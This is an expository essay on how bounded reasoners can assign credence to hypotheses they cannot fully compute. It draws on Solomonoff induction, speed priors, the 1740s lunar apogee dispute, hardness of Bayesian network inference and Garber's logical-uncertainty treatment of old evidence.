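# How bounded reasoners should assign credence to hypotheses they cannot fully compute

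## Why Bayes' rule stalls when a hypothesis is too costly to compute

In Bayesian epistemology, a credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The rules of probability require a reasoner's credences to be consistent with one another and govern how they should change when evidence arrives. Statisticians compare models this way, and much of machine learning uses the same ideas.

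Standard Bayesian theory assumes that a reasoner can work out every consequence of every hypothesis without using any time or memory. People and computers are bounded reasoners, which means they have limited amounts of both. A hypothesis that can be written down in a few lines may make predictions that would take centuries to work out. Such a hypothesis may well be true, but the standard theory gives no rule for what to believe about it once the data come in, and no replacement has won general agreement.

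### The rule, with numbers

A hypothesis, in the sense that matters here, is a claim definite enough to fix a probability for anything one might observe. The probability it gives to the data that actually arrived is its likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, which is the credence held before the data, and the result, after rescaling, is the posterior, the credence held afterwards:

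$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $D$ is the data. The denominator $P(D)$ is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses being considered. It makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose a machine prints ones and zeros. The probability that each digit is a one is 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.5 under hypothesis B. Someone starts with credence 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and the machine prints 1, 1, 1. The likelihood of A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and that of B is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.146 and 0.100. Dividing each by their sum, 0.246, gives posteriors of 0.59 for A, nearly triple its prior, and 0.41 for B.

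The reasoner can predict the next digit without choosing a single hypothesis, by taking the average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by credence. This average, called the mixture, gave the first digit a 0.58 chance of being a one and gives the fourth a 0.74 chance.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a guarantee about how well mixtures predict. A predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the data, so lower is better. A mixture's log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most $-\log P(H)$, which is larger for hypotheses with lower priors. This is because $P(D)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $P(H)\,P(D\mid H)$, so $P(D)$ must be at least as large as that term. In the example, using base-2 logarithms, the mixture's loss is 2.02 bits and A's is 0.46 bits. The difference of about 1.57 bits is within the limit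 of 2.32. The bound holds for every sequence of data, whether or not any of the hypotheses is true.

### The missing number

A third hypothesis, C, says that the machine is running a particular program, which is written out in full. Any computer available to the reasoner would take a thousand years to produce the program's first digit, though the machine is faster. The program involves no chance, so the likelihood of C is 1 if the program's first three digits are 1, 1, 1, and 0 otherwise. C gets a prior of 0.10, and the priors of the other two hypotheses shrink in proportion.

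| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior if C's program prints 1, 1, 1 | Posterior if it prints anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 |

Bayes' rule gives no answer here because one of its inputs, $P(D\mid C)$, is missing. The denominator for every hypothesis, $P(D)$, depends on that input, so a reasoner who cannot run C does not know what credence to have in A or B either. The reasoner can compute only the ratio of A to B, which is 1.46 to 1 in both columns.

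The reasoner is unsure about C in two ways. Whether the machine is running that program is an empirical question, which the reasoner can investigate by watching the machine. What the program would print is a logical question. The answer follows from the program text, so finding it takes a lot of computing but no observation of the machine. The standard theory allows only empirical uncertainty. If one claim entails another, the rules of probability require at least as much credence in the second as in the first, so every mathematical truth gets credence 1. The assumption that a reasoner knows all the consequences of what it believes is called logical omniscience. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives an example of how far people fall short of it. Most people offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds would fail,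 although the answer (181 and 457) follows from arithmetic they are sure of.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider reasoners who are part of the world they reason about, and so are smaller than it. Such a reasoner might know the true physics and initial conditions of its universe and still be able to derive the consequences only very roughly. This is a problem for a Bayesian because testing hypotheses by Bayes' rule requires a definite probability for each observation under each hypothesis. Without that, they write, one does not know "how much credit to give the belief for making predictions". They compare this to not knowing on which side of a pair of scales to put the weights. They argue that putting weights on both sides until a proof removes one does not solve the problem, because the beliefs then swing back and forth forever.

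A reasoner may give the true hypothesis a substantial prior and still be unable to update it, because it cannot compute how well that hypothesis has predicted the data. This problem is separate from the more familiar one about realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. Demski and Garrabrant list several harms that occur when realizability fails, including posteriors that never settle and badly wrong estimates of hidden quantities, although the bound on predictive loss still holds.

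The difficulty would vanish with unlimited computing. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the ideal that assumes it. It is a mixture over all computer programs that print sequences of digits. If coin flips were fed as a program to a universal machine, one that can run any program, a given program of $n$ bits would turn up with probability $2^{-n}$. That is its prior, so shorter programs start out ahead. The mixture is then updated by Bayes' rule, and the bound on loss now covers every computable predictor: however long the data run, the mixture falls behind the best of them by no more than a fixed number of bits. But no computer can run it, however fast. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of prediction, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the method gives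 probability one half or less. The method loses at least one bit on every digit, yet the sequence is computable because the method is, so some program predicts it perfectly. One can cut every program off after a set number of steps, and Solomonoff thought of the ideal as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approach. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because any computable approximation gives up the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive, and the theory offers no guidance on which approximations are better in the short term. That guidance is what one would need for C, which has printed nothing by the cut-off.

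### Clairaut and the Moon

This problem also arises outside contrived programs. In the 1740s, a very similar problem with Newton's law of gravitation misled three of the best mathematicians in Europe.

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, which the Sun's pull slowly turns, so that the apogee, the point farthest from the Earth, travels all the way round in a little under nine years. Newton's inverse-square law determines how fast this should happen, but calculating the rate means solving for the motion of three bodies at once, which can only be done approximately. On 15 November 1747, Alexis Clairaut told a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had repeated the calculation many times and kept getting 18 years (Bodenmann, 2010, *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*). *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (IMCCE, 2022) gives the computed advance as 1°31′28″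 per revolution, half of what astronomers observed. Leonhard Euler and Jean le Rond d'Alembert had also calculated half the observed rate.

Clairaut concluded that the law was wrong, or at least incomplete. He proposed an extra term that would matter at the distance of the Moon and nearly vanish at the distance of the Sun. (Bodenmann gives the term as an inverse cube; *Clairaut, Alexis-Claude* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, gives an inverse fourth power.) D'Alembert kept the law and postulated an additional force, perhaps magnetic. Euler also thought the law needed correcting. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (Nauenberg 2015) quotes him admitting that he had neglected several small terms in the calculation, but adding that he had looked into them and they would be "far from sufficient" to make up the difference.

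They were sufficient. In modern notation the advance of the apogee, as a fraction of each revolution, is a series in powers of $m$, the ratio of the month to the year, which is about 0.075:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}m^2+\tfrac{225}{32}m^3+\tfrac{4071}{128}m^4+\cdots$$

The first term does not dominate, even though $m is so small, because the coefficients grow almost as fast as the powers of $m$ shrink. The first term alone gives a period of 17.8 years, two terms give 10.5, and three give 9.2, while astronomers measure 8.85. *Historical note*, from a University of Texas text on celestial mechanics, remarks that this series converges slowly, while the matching series for the drift of the nodes, another slow turning of the lunar orbit, converges fairly quickly. So a first approximation that was nearly right for one feature of the orbit was off by a factor of two for a similar one, and this difference was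 not apparent from the problem itself.

Clairaut found the mistake by carrying the calculation further, in late 1748 according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography. He sent sealed accounts of the result to London and Paris so that nobody could claim to have corrected him, then withdrew his new law before the Academy on 17 May 1749. After going through the work, Euler wrote to him that the inverse-square law could be regarded as solidly established only since this discovery.

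The astronomers' figure for the apogee stayed the same throughout. The law went from apparent refutation to its best confirmation yet only because people had worked out more of its consequences.

### Three ways to get it wrong

The simplest mistake is to drop C because nobody can say what it predicts, and to divide its credence between A and B. This is tempting, and often there is no alternative, but a credence of zero is permanent under Bayes' rule, since zero times any likelihood is zero. If C is true, the reasoner has given up realizability by choice. Even if somebody later finds a shortcut and runs the program, updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise C's credence above zero.

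Another mistake, the one made over the apogee, is to score a crude approximation as though it were exact. Suppose, generously, that astronomers' estimates of the apogee's period had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one year. Scored on the first term of the series, Newton's law misses by nine standard deviations, and its likelihood is about $10^{17}$ times smaller than that of a law which hits the observed value. With two terms the factor is about 4, and with three there is almost no difference. The law and the data are the same in each case, so the factor of $10^{17}$ comes from cutting the calculation short and is not evidence against the law. A sound score would have widened the prediction to allow for what the omitted terms might add, as error bars do in numerical work. This would have been hard, though, since Euler did consider the omitted terms and was confidently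 wrong about them.

One can also give a lower prior to programs that take longer to run. Such priors have serious defenders and make the mixture computable, but they assume that the world is probably easy to compute. The Moon's motion does not depend on how many terms anyone needs to calculate it. In 1747, such a prior would probably have favoured Clairaut's modified law of gravity, which he could fit to the motion of the Moon's apogee with a short calculation, over the plain inverse-square law, which needed a long one.

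### What to ask of a method

These mistakes suggest that any better method should lower credence in a hypothesis because it predicted badly, not merely because nobody has yet derived its predictions.

Taken alone, the demand is too easy to satisfy, because anyone can protect a favourite theory by declaring that the calculations are never good enough. Euler came close to recommending this. After Clairaut's success, he wrote of the irregular motions of Jupiter and Saturn that if calculation and observation disagreed, one would always be justified in doubting the calculation and not the theory (quoted in Nauenberg). This worked well for Newton's theory for a long time, but as a general policy it makes a theory immune to evidence. It would have failed for Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law allows. The calculations there were sound, and explaining the orbit required replacing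 Newton's law with general relativity.

The second requirement is that a hypothesis gets no credit for predictions that nobody has derived from it. The naturalist Buffon, who attacked Clairaut's extra term at the time, was right about the law, but he argued that laws of nature ought to be simple. That may justify a high prior, but it doesn't show that the law passed the test of the apogee, because Buffon had derived nothing about the apogee. Successful predictions can also mislead when their accuracy comes from something other than the hypothesis. Tobias Mayer's lunar tables of 1753 could give a ship's longitude to within one degree, but as *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025) observes, they were semi-empirical and left open whether Newton's law could account for all of the Moon's irregularities. Part of the tables' accuracy came from fitting them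 to observations, so that part should not be credited to the law.

It is hard to meet both demands at once. In the example of the machine that printed three ones, A has gained on B by a factor of nearly six, so C cannot keep its old odds against both of them. Leaving C at exactly 0.10 amounts to giving it a likelihood of 0.246, the average for its two rivals, so C gains on B even though nobody has computed any of its predictions. If one instead treats the output of C's program as coin tosses, with one chance in eight of being 1, 1, 1, C keeps its odds against B but drops to 0.05, even if its program would have printed exactly those digits. One can defend the drop on the grounds that anyone relying on A would have expected ones, while nobody could have used C to predict anything. One can also object that the drop still penalizes C for being uncomputed. A method has to settle which rivals an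 uncomputed hypothesis should keep its odds against until it is computed, and Bayes' rule does not specify this.

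## Hard-to-run hypotheses: hardness results and priors that charge for time

Hypothesis C is slow by design. Many of the models scientists use are easier to score, but for one very common family, no method can be fast every time unless a conjecture that most computer scientists believe turns out to be false.

### What the hardness results cover

The family is that of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run between variables, never in a loop. Each variable comes with a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In a medical network the parents might be diseases and the children symptoms. The probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable:

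$$\Pr[X_1,\dots,X_n]=\prod_i \Pr[X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i]$$

Such a model is easy to write down but hard to use for inference, which means working out the probability of some variables, such as the diseases, from the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, a result Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

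The result holds because a network can encode the satisfiability problem, which is as hard as anything in NP. This is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to a formula's $n$ true-or-false variables makes the formula true. The network represents the variables as $n$ fair coins and has further nodes that compute the formula from them. If $k$ of the $2^n$ assignments make the formula true, it comes out true with probability $k/2^n$. Anyone who could compute that probability exactly could find $k$, and so could tell whether any assignment works.

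Settling for an approximate answer does not help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate the right probability to within a guaranteed factor or to within a guaranteed distance. The same network can be used to show the first result, because an estimate within any fixed factor of the truth must be zero exactly when $k$ is zero. For the second, we can add an alarm that always rings when the formula is true and otherwise rings with probability $4^{-n}$. If the alarm has rung and the formula has no solution, the probability that the formula came out true is 0. If the formula has even one solution, that probability is at least $1/(1+2^{-n})$, which for 50 variables differs from 1 by less than $10^{-15}$. So any estimate with an error clearly below 0.5 reveals whether the formula has a solution. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* gives the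 same limit of 0.5. Answering "one half" every time guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any calculation.

These are worst-case results. If the conjecture is right, every fast method must fail on some networks, but it may still succeed on the typical one, or on every network a doctor would draw, because real networks often have structure that an algorithm can exploit. The hardness also depends on extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that a single observed variable is enough to make the problem NP-hard when the tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They give a fast randomized algorithm for networks without such probabilities. In Huggins's statement of the condition, the probability of any value of a variable may vary, as its parents change, by at most a factor polynomial in the size of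 the network. The alarm breaks this condition because its factor is $4^n$. Huggins concludes that determinism is the source of the difficulty, which is a problem for C because its program involves no chance.

### A thousand bits from a 128-bit seed

A worst-case result doesn't establish how often hard cases occur. Cryptographers need them to occur almost always, and one of their standard tools is a clearer example than C.

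A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random string of bits, called the seed, into a much longer stream. If the generator is good, no fast algorithm that sees the beginning of the stream can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of cryptography relies on them.

Let hypothesis G be that a stream of bits comes from a particular generator of this sort, with a 128-bit seed and all seeds equally likely. Its rival is a fair coin. After 1,000 bits the coin's likelihood is $2^{-1000}$. The likelihood of G is $k\times 2^{-128}$, where $k$ is now the number of seeds whose stream begins with those 1,000 bits. If exactly one seed fits, the ratio is

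$$\frac{2^{-128}}{2^{-1000}}=2^{872}$$

in favour of G, and if none fits, G is refuted. The prior hardly matters. Someone who gave G one chance in a million, or about $2^{-20}$, should end up with odds of $2^{852}$ to 1 in its favour. A reasoner with unlimited computing would lose at most about 148 bits on the whole stream, however long it ran (20 for the prior and 128 for the seed), and would soon be predicting each new bit with near certainty.

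A bounded reasoner has to find the seed. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible seeds, and a machine that tried $10^{18}$ a second would need ten trillion years to try them all. Without the seed, the reasoner should still assign probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1, because any guess it has the resources to compute will be right about half the time. Assigning 1/2 loses exactly one bit per digit, while assigning 0.9 to such a guess loses 1.74 bits on average.

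The right credence in G itself is less obvious. If the generator is good, no fast test can distinguish its streams from coin tosses. Any fast rule for revising credence in G must therefore behave almost identically on both, or it would be such a test. It cannot raise credence in G when G is true without raising it about as often when the coin is real. So the best credence the reasoner can hold after 1,000 bits is roughly the one it started with. This is consistent with the likelihood ratio of G to the coin, which is exactly 1 when averaged over everything a fair coin might have produced.

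G should receive 872 bits of credit here, but the reasoner cannot give it that credit. No better updating method would change this, so we cannot reasonably require a method to always give a true hypothesis the credit it is due. We can still require the method to keep G's credence above zero until the credit becomes computable. If someone then supplies the seed, the reasoner can run the generator once, compare 1,000 bits and give G the full credit immediately.

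### Charging for running time

G is cheap to run once one has the seed. Other hypotheses are expensive to run even when fully specified, and the best-known proposal for dealing with them lowers their prior according to their running time. It goes back to a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s. For a string of data $x$,

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\,|p|+\log t(p,x)\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length in bits of a program that prints $x$ and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. With base-2 logarithms, a 200-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 220. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

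This exchange rate comes from searching for a program whose length and running time are both unknown. In phase $i$, Levin's method runs every program $p$ of length up to $i$ for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so a program that needs $t$ steps finishes in the first phase where $i \ge |p|+\log t$. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior, the speed prior, which he published under that name in 2002. One can sample from it by tossing a coin until it comes up heads, doubling a time budget at each toss, and then feeding further coin tosses to a universal machine as its program, with the budget halved for every bit the machine reads. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this gives $x$ the probability

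$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs that print $x$. They also propose a variant, $S_{Kt}$, which charges for length once instead of twice:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Such a prior makes the missing likelihood negligible. After $k$ phases, the unfinished programs can add at most $2^{-k}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$, whatever they would have printed, so one can stop once this bound is a small fraction of the total. In Solomonoff induction, which penalizes programs only for length, nobody can compute when it is safe to stop.

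$S_{Kt}$ penalizes slow hypotheses even when they are true. A program that needs $t(n)$ steps to print the first $n$ observations gets a penalty of $\log_2 t(n)$ bits on top of the penalty for its length. If $t(n)$ is a polynomial $n^c$, the time penalty is $c\log_2 n$ bits, which grows very slowly, but if $t(n)=2^{an}$, it is $an$ bits, which grows in proportion to the data.

| Running time for $n$ observations | Charge at $n=100$ | At $n=1{,}000$ | At $n=10{,}000$ |
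|---|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | 20 bits | 30 bits | 40 bits |
| $2^{n/10}$ | 10 bits | 100 bits | 1,000 bits |
| $2^{n/2}$ | 50 bits | 500 bits | 5,000 bits |
| $2^n$ | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

A hypothesis that predicts every binary digit correctly gains one bit per observation over one that treats the digits as fair coin flips. The prior's penalty for computing time soon becomes negligible relative to this gain in the top row, but cancels it in the bottom row.

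The time penalty hurts the true hypothesis more when its rival is a decent approximation. Suppose a fast program assigns probability 0.9 to its prediction of each digit and is right nine times in ten. It loses about 0.47 bits per observation, while the true program predicts perfectly and loses none, so the evidence favours the true program by 469 bits after 1,000 observations. But if the true program's running time doubles with every second observation, its penalty is 500 bits. If the programs are equally long, the approximation is then ahead by 31 bits, or about two billion to one, and its lead keeps growing.

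A long delay is less serious if it happens only once. On a machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second, C needs a thousand years, or about $2^{95}$ steps, to produce its first digit. C would start 95 bits behind, but if its later digits came quickly, it could catch up in a few hundred observations. The penalty on Newton's law in 1747 would have been small, since a calculation a hundred times as long lowers a hypothesis's prior by less than seven bits.

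### What the charge buys

In return for the charge, there is a guarantee about prediction. Filan and colleagues consider a predictor that loses between 0 and 1 on each digit, for example 1 for a wrong guess. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss of someone who knows the true probabilities $\mu$, and $L_S$ that of someone who predicts with $S_{Kt}$. If a polynomial-time algorithm can compute $\mu$ at least to within a constant factor, then

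$$L_S-L_\mu\le 2D+2\sqrt{L_\mu D}$$

where $D$ grows only like $\log n$. If knowing the truth would still mean 10,000 errors and $D$ is 20, using $S_{Kt}$ adds at most 934. If the truth is deterministic, $L_\mu$ is zero and the total number of errors grows only logarithmically.

Their proof works because the time penalty is small. Programs that decode the data using $\mu$ run in polynomial time, so $S_{Kt}(x)$ is never smaller than $\mu(x)$ divided by some polynomial, and $D$ is the expected logarithm of $\mu(x)/S_{Kt}(x)$. The argument fails for Schmidhuber's original prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, when the data involve chance. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes length twice, so the proof has to compare it with $\mu(x)^2$, and the resulting bound grows as fast as the length of the data. Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ only on deterministic sequences, and suspect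 that it does not hold in general.

These priors are computable, but the known methods take exponential time for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$, and no polynomial-time method can exist for either. Putnam's argument applies here too. If a polynomial-time predictor could approximate $S_{Kt}$, a polynomial-time program could print a sequence on which that predictor is wrong every time, yet by the theorem the predictor should make few errors on that sequence.

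Filan and colleagues show that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes only polynomial time to compute along any sequence that a polynomial-time program prints. The generator's stream is such a sequence, but this is consistent with what was said about the seed because the number of steps includes a constant factor of about $2^{2|p|}$. The program $p$ contains the 128-bit seed, so the factor is at least $2^{256}$, and trying all the seeds would be far quicker. The speed prior rightly gives the stream a high probability, but the bounded reasoner cannot find this out.

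### Quantum mechanics as an expensive hypothesis

Speed priors give less credence to true hypotheses that are slow to compute, which matters more if the world contains such truths. Quantum mechanics is the best candidate. Describing $n$ qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, takes $2^n$ numbers in general, and the straightforward way to simulate them on an ordinary computer updates those numbers at every step. Each extra qubit doubles the work, and 70 qubits already require about $10^{21}$ numbers. The difficulty also arises outside quantum computers. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) points out that strongly interacting electrons can be hard to simulate in more than one dimension, even in a highly simplified model of real superconducting materials.

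A speed prior's penalty on quantum mechanics depends on the data. For repeated experiments on the same 70 qubits, the penalty is around 70 bits plus a little for the length of the calculation, and the evidence from enough repetitions will outweigh it. The penalty grows as fast as the evidence only if the quantum system grows in proportion to the record of observations, as it might in a hypothesis about the whole universe.

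Schmidhuber applied his prior to that case in *The New AI* (2003), which assumes that a deterministic program computes the universe and that this program was chosen according to the speed prior or something close to it. He inferred that apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, come from a fast pseudorandom generator. He conceded that this might be impossible to refute within any fixed time because, as the example of the seed shows, a good generator would pass every test anyone had the computing power to run. He also predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", since it would use up exponentially growing resources. He later put this more strongly, calling quantum computation "sexy, but dead" in a November 2012 talk published as *In the beginning was the code* (2013).

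Quantum computing has since made progress. Qubits are error-prone, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit, which helps only if the physical qubits have low enough error rates. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* describes how a team at Google met this condition in 2024: as the team added physical qubits, the logical qubit's error rate dropped sharply. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports a failure rate of 0.0005% on a processor made by the company Quantinuum. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, December 2026) describes a machine with 70 logical qubits doing work that would take supercomputers years.

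The words "large scale" leave some room for the prediction to be right. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* notes that an experiment Quantinuum announced in October 2026, with about one error in 200,000 rounds of checking, stored information but did no calculation. Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) used Quantinuum's processors to run the first complete algorithms built wholly from fault-tolerant parts, but the algorithms were small (*Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*). Still, someone who expected exponentially growing resource needs to stop these machines should have expected error rates to rise with size, and so far they have fallen.

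Defenders of speed priors can reply in two ways. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum mechanics efficiently, so the true program may be fast after all. Alternatively, they can define the prior on a quantum computer, which can simulate quantum mechanics efficiently. The second reply is a major concession. Ordinary universal machines can simulate one another with only polynomial slowdown, so choosing among them never turns a penalty that is logarithmic in running time into one that is proportional to it. Choosing between an ordinary and a quantum machine might, and then setting the prior requires knowing beforehand which kind of computer can simulate nature efficiently.

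### Using a hypothesis and believing it

Schmidhuber defends the prior with a claim about how the world came to be. If some process with limited resources is computing all possible universes, it should use the fastest method, and most copies of any given observer will then live in universes that are quick to compute. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he imagines a "Great Programmer" who is less willing to run a computation the longer it takes. This argument gives a reason to think slow hypotheses improbable only to someone who accepts this picture, and the progress of quantum computing counts somewhat against the picture.

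A more modest defence of speed priors does not assume a Great Programmer. A reasoner can predict only with hypotheses it can run, so giving weight to the others does not improve its predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adopts a speed prior for this sort of practical reason, since it is easier to compute than Solomonoff's prior. The theorem of Filan and colleagues also supports this defence, because it shows that penalising slow hypotheses does little harm in a world that is easy to compute.

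This seems right as advice about what to run. Levin's formula began as a search schedule, and a searcher who knows nothing else has good reason to try short, fast programs first. But whether a hypothesis is worth running is a separate question from whether it is true. In the earlier example, someone who took their credences from $S_{Kt}$ would offer odds of two billion to one against a hypothesis that had predicted 1,000 digits without a mistake. Anyone with a faster computer would gladly take that bet. Credence in a hypothesis also matters for decisions that don't involve running it, such as whether to build a better machine or look for a shortcut. A reasoner who has already lowered their credence because the hypothesis is slow will undervalue both.

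Favouring speed can also make predictions worse. A review of proposals to use speed priors in training AI systems, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, lists the worry that these priors reward shortcuts, which may fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. The first approximation to the Moon's orbit was such a shortcut. It worked for the nodes but failed for the apogee.

One remedy is to use running time only to decide what to compute next, not to set credences, but this removes the time penalty that let the reasoner ignore unfinished programs. A program like C then keeps its full weight in the mixture, and the reasoner needs some credence about what C would print.

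## Treating mathematical facts as ordinary uncertain events

The most direct way to get that credence is to treat the output of C's program as an uncertain event, like tomorrow's weather. The reasoner gives each possible output a probability and updates by Bayes' rule when somebody runs the program or proves something about it. This is incompatible with the standard theory, which assumes logical omniscience.

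Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, remarked in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the bet could win. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, addressed the problem by changing what counts as possible. The standard theory counts a state of affairs as possible if it involves no contradiction, whereas Hacking counts it as possible for a person if that person does not know it to be false. Someone who has not computed the digit can then give each of the ten candidates a credence of 0.1. A logical truth needs credence 1 only if the person knows it, and Hacking does not assume that someone who knows two premises has drawn the conclusion that follows from them.

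This leaves few rules for credences. Haim Gaifman keeps more in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He defines credences on a limited set of sentences and applies the laws of probability only to the logical connections the reasoner can establish within that set. A theorem whose proof needs sentences from outside the set may keep a credence below 1. Thinking longer amounts to enlarging the set, which adds connections and can change the credences.

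### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

The best-known version of the repair came from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves around the Sun by roughly 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers had known about the unexplained excess for decades and put it at about 43 arcseconds. In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, added 43 arcseconds a century to the movement. He and others took this as strong evidence for the theory.

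Bayes' rule, however, seems to imply that known data can never support a new theory. As the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out, a Bayesian in 1915 was already certain of the 43 arcseconds. If $P(D)=1$, then $P(D\mid H)=1$ for every hypothesis with nonzero credence, so the posterior equals the prior. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, blames the assumption of logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known that general relativity implied the 43 arcseconds as soon as anyone wrote the theory down, and would have allowed for it in the prior. Einstein had to do the calculation, and the result was not certain in advance. He and Michele Besso had done the same calculation in 1913 for an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. In November 1915 he learned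 a fact about his theory, without making any new observation of Mercury.

Garber's solution is to give such facts credences of their own. Let $h$ be the theory and $e$ the old evidence. He treats "$h$ entails $e$" as a single unanalysed sentence, alongside $h$ and $e$, in a small language built for the problem. The laws of probability then govern only how these sentences combine through "and", "or" and "not", so "$h$ entails $e$" can have any credence between 0 and 1. He adds a rule that anyone certain of both $h$ and "$h$ entails $e$" must be certain of $e$, which gives "$h$ entails $e$" some of its meaning. When the reasoner proves the entailment, they update on it by Bayes' rule as they would on an observation.

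In his example, a reasoner has credence 1 in $e$, 0.4 in $h$, 0.4 in "$h$ entails $e$", and 0.3 in the last two both being true. Proving the entailment raises the credence in $h$ to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Garber proves that the rules allow such a rise, but the rules do not require it. If we change the 0.3 to 0.1 and keep the other three figures, every rule still holds, and the same discovery lowers $h$ from 0.4 to 0.25. Others have since tried to explain why credence should rise. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that two such attempts from 2015 are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, thinks that no such approach can solve the problem of old evidence and that the classical theory answers it straightforwardly. Even if he is right, Garber's device may be useful for hypotheses like C, where the difficulty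 is that nobody has done the derivation yet.

### Averaging over the possible results

C lacked a likelihood. Once the possible results of the derivation have credences, the reasoner can form one by averaging over them:

$$P(D\mid H)=\sum_r P(r\mid H)\,P(D\mid H,r)$$

Here $r$ ranges over every result the uncomputed derivation might yield. Suppose that in 1747 Clairaut had allowed one chance in ten that the omitted terms would bring the apogee's period to the observed value. The odds of Newton's law against a rival that predicted that value would then have fallen by at most a factor of ten. Treating the crude approximation as exact lowered them by a factor of $10^{17}$.

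Let hypothesis J be that the machine from the first section prints a one with probability 0.9 if a certain remote digit of pi is even and 0.1 if it is odd. Nobody has computed the digit, so the reasoner gives each case a credence of 0.5. The machine has printed 1, 1, 1. The likelihood of J is 0.729 if the digit is even and 0.001 if it is odd, so its overall likelihood is the average, 0.365. That is half the likelihood of A and nearly three times that of B. If somebody later computes the digit and it is even, J's likelihood becomes 0.729, and its credence rises to exactly what it would have been if the reasoner had known the digit from the start. If the digit is odd, J's likelihood falls to 0.001 and J is almost ruled out.

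Under J, all three digits depend on the same uncomputed fact, so their chances can't be multiplied as if they were independent. The first digit has a chance of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 of being a one. If J is true and the first digit is a one, the digit of pi is probably even, so the chance that the second is a one rises to 0.82, and after another one it rises to 0.89. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 0.365 again. Using 0.5 for every digit would give 0.125, and the error grows with more data. After ten ones, the likelihood would be almost 180 times too small, because a single gap in the reasoner's knowledge would lower it again at every observation. In the lunar case, the same mistake over five measurements of the apogee would have turned a factor of ten into a factor of 100,000.

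Someone who takes J seriously therefore learns about pi by watching the machine. If J were certain, the machine would be a noisy instrument for reading that digit. People already learn the results of arithmetic from a physical device when they use a pocket calculator.

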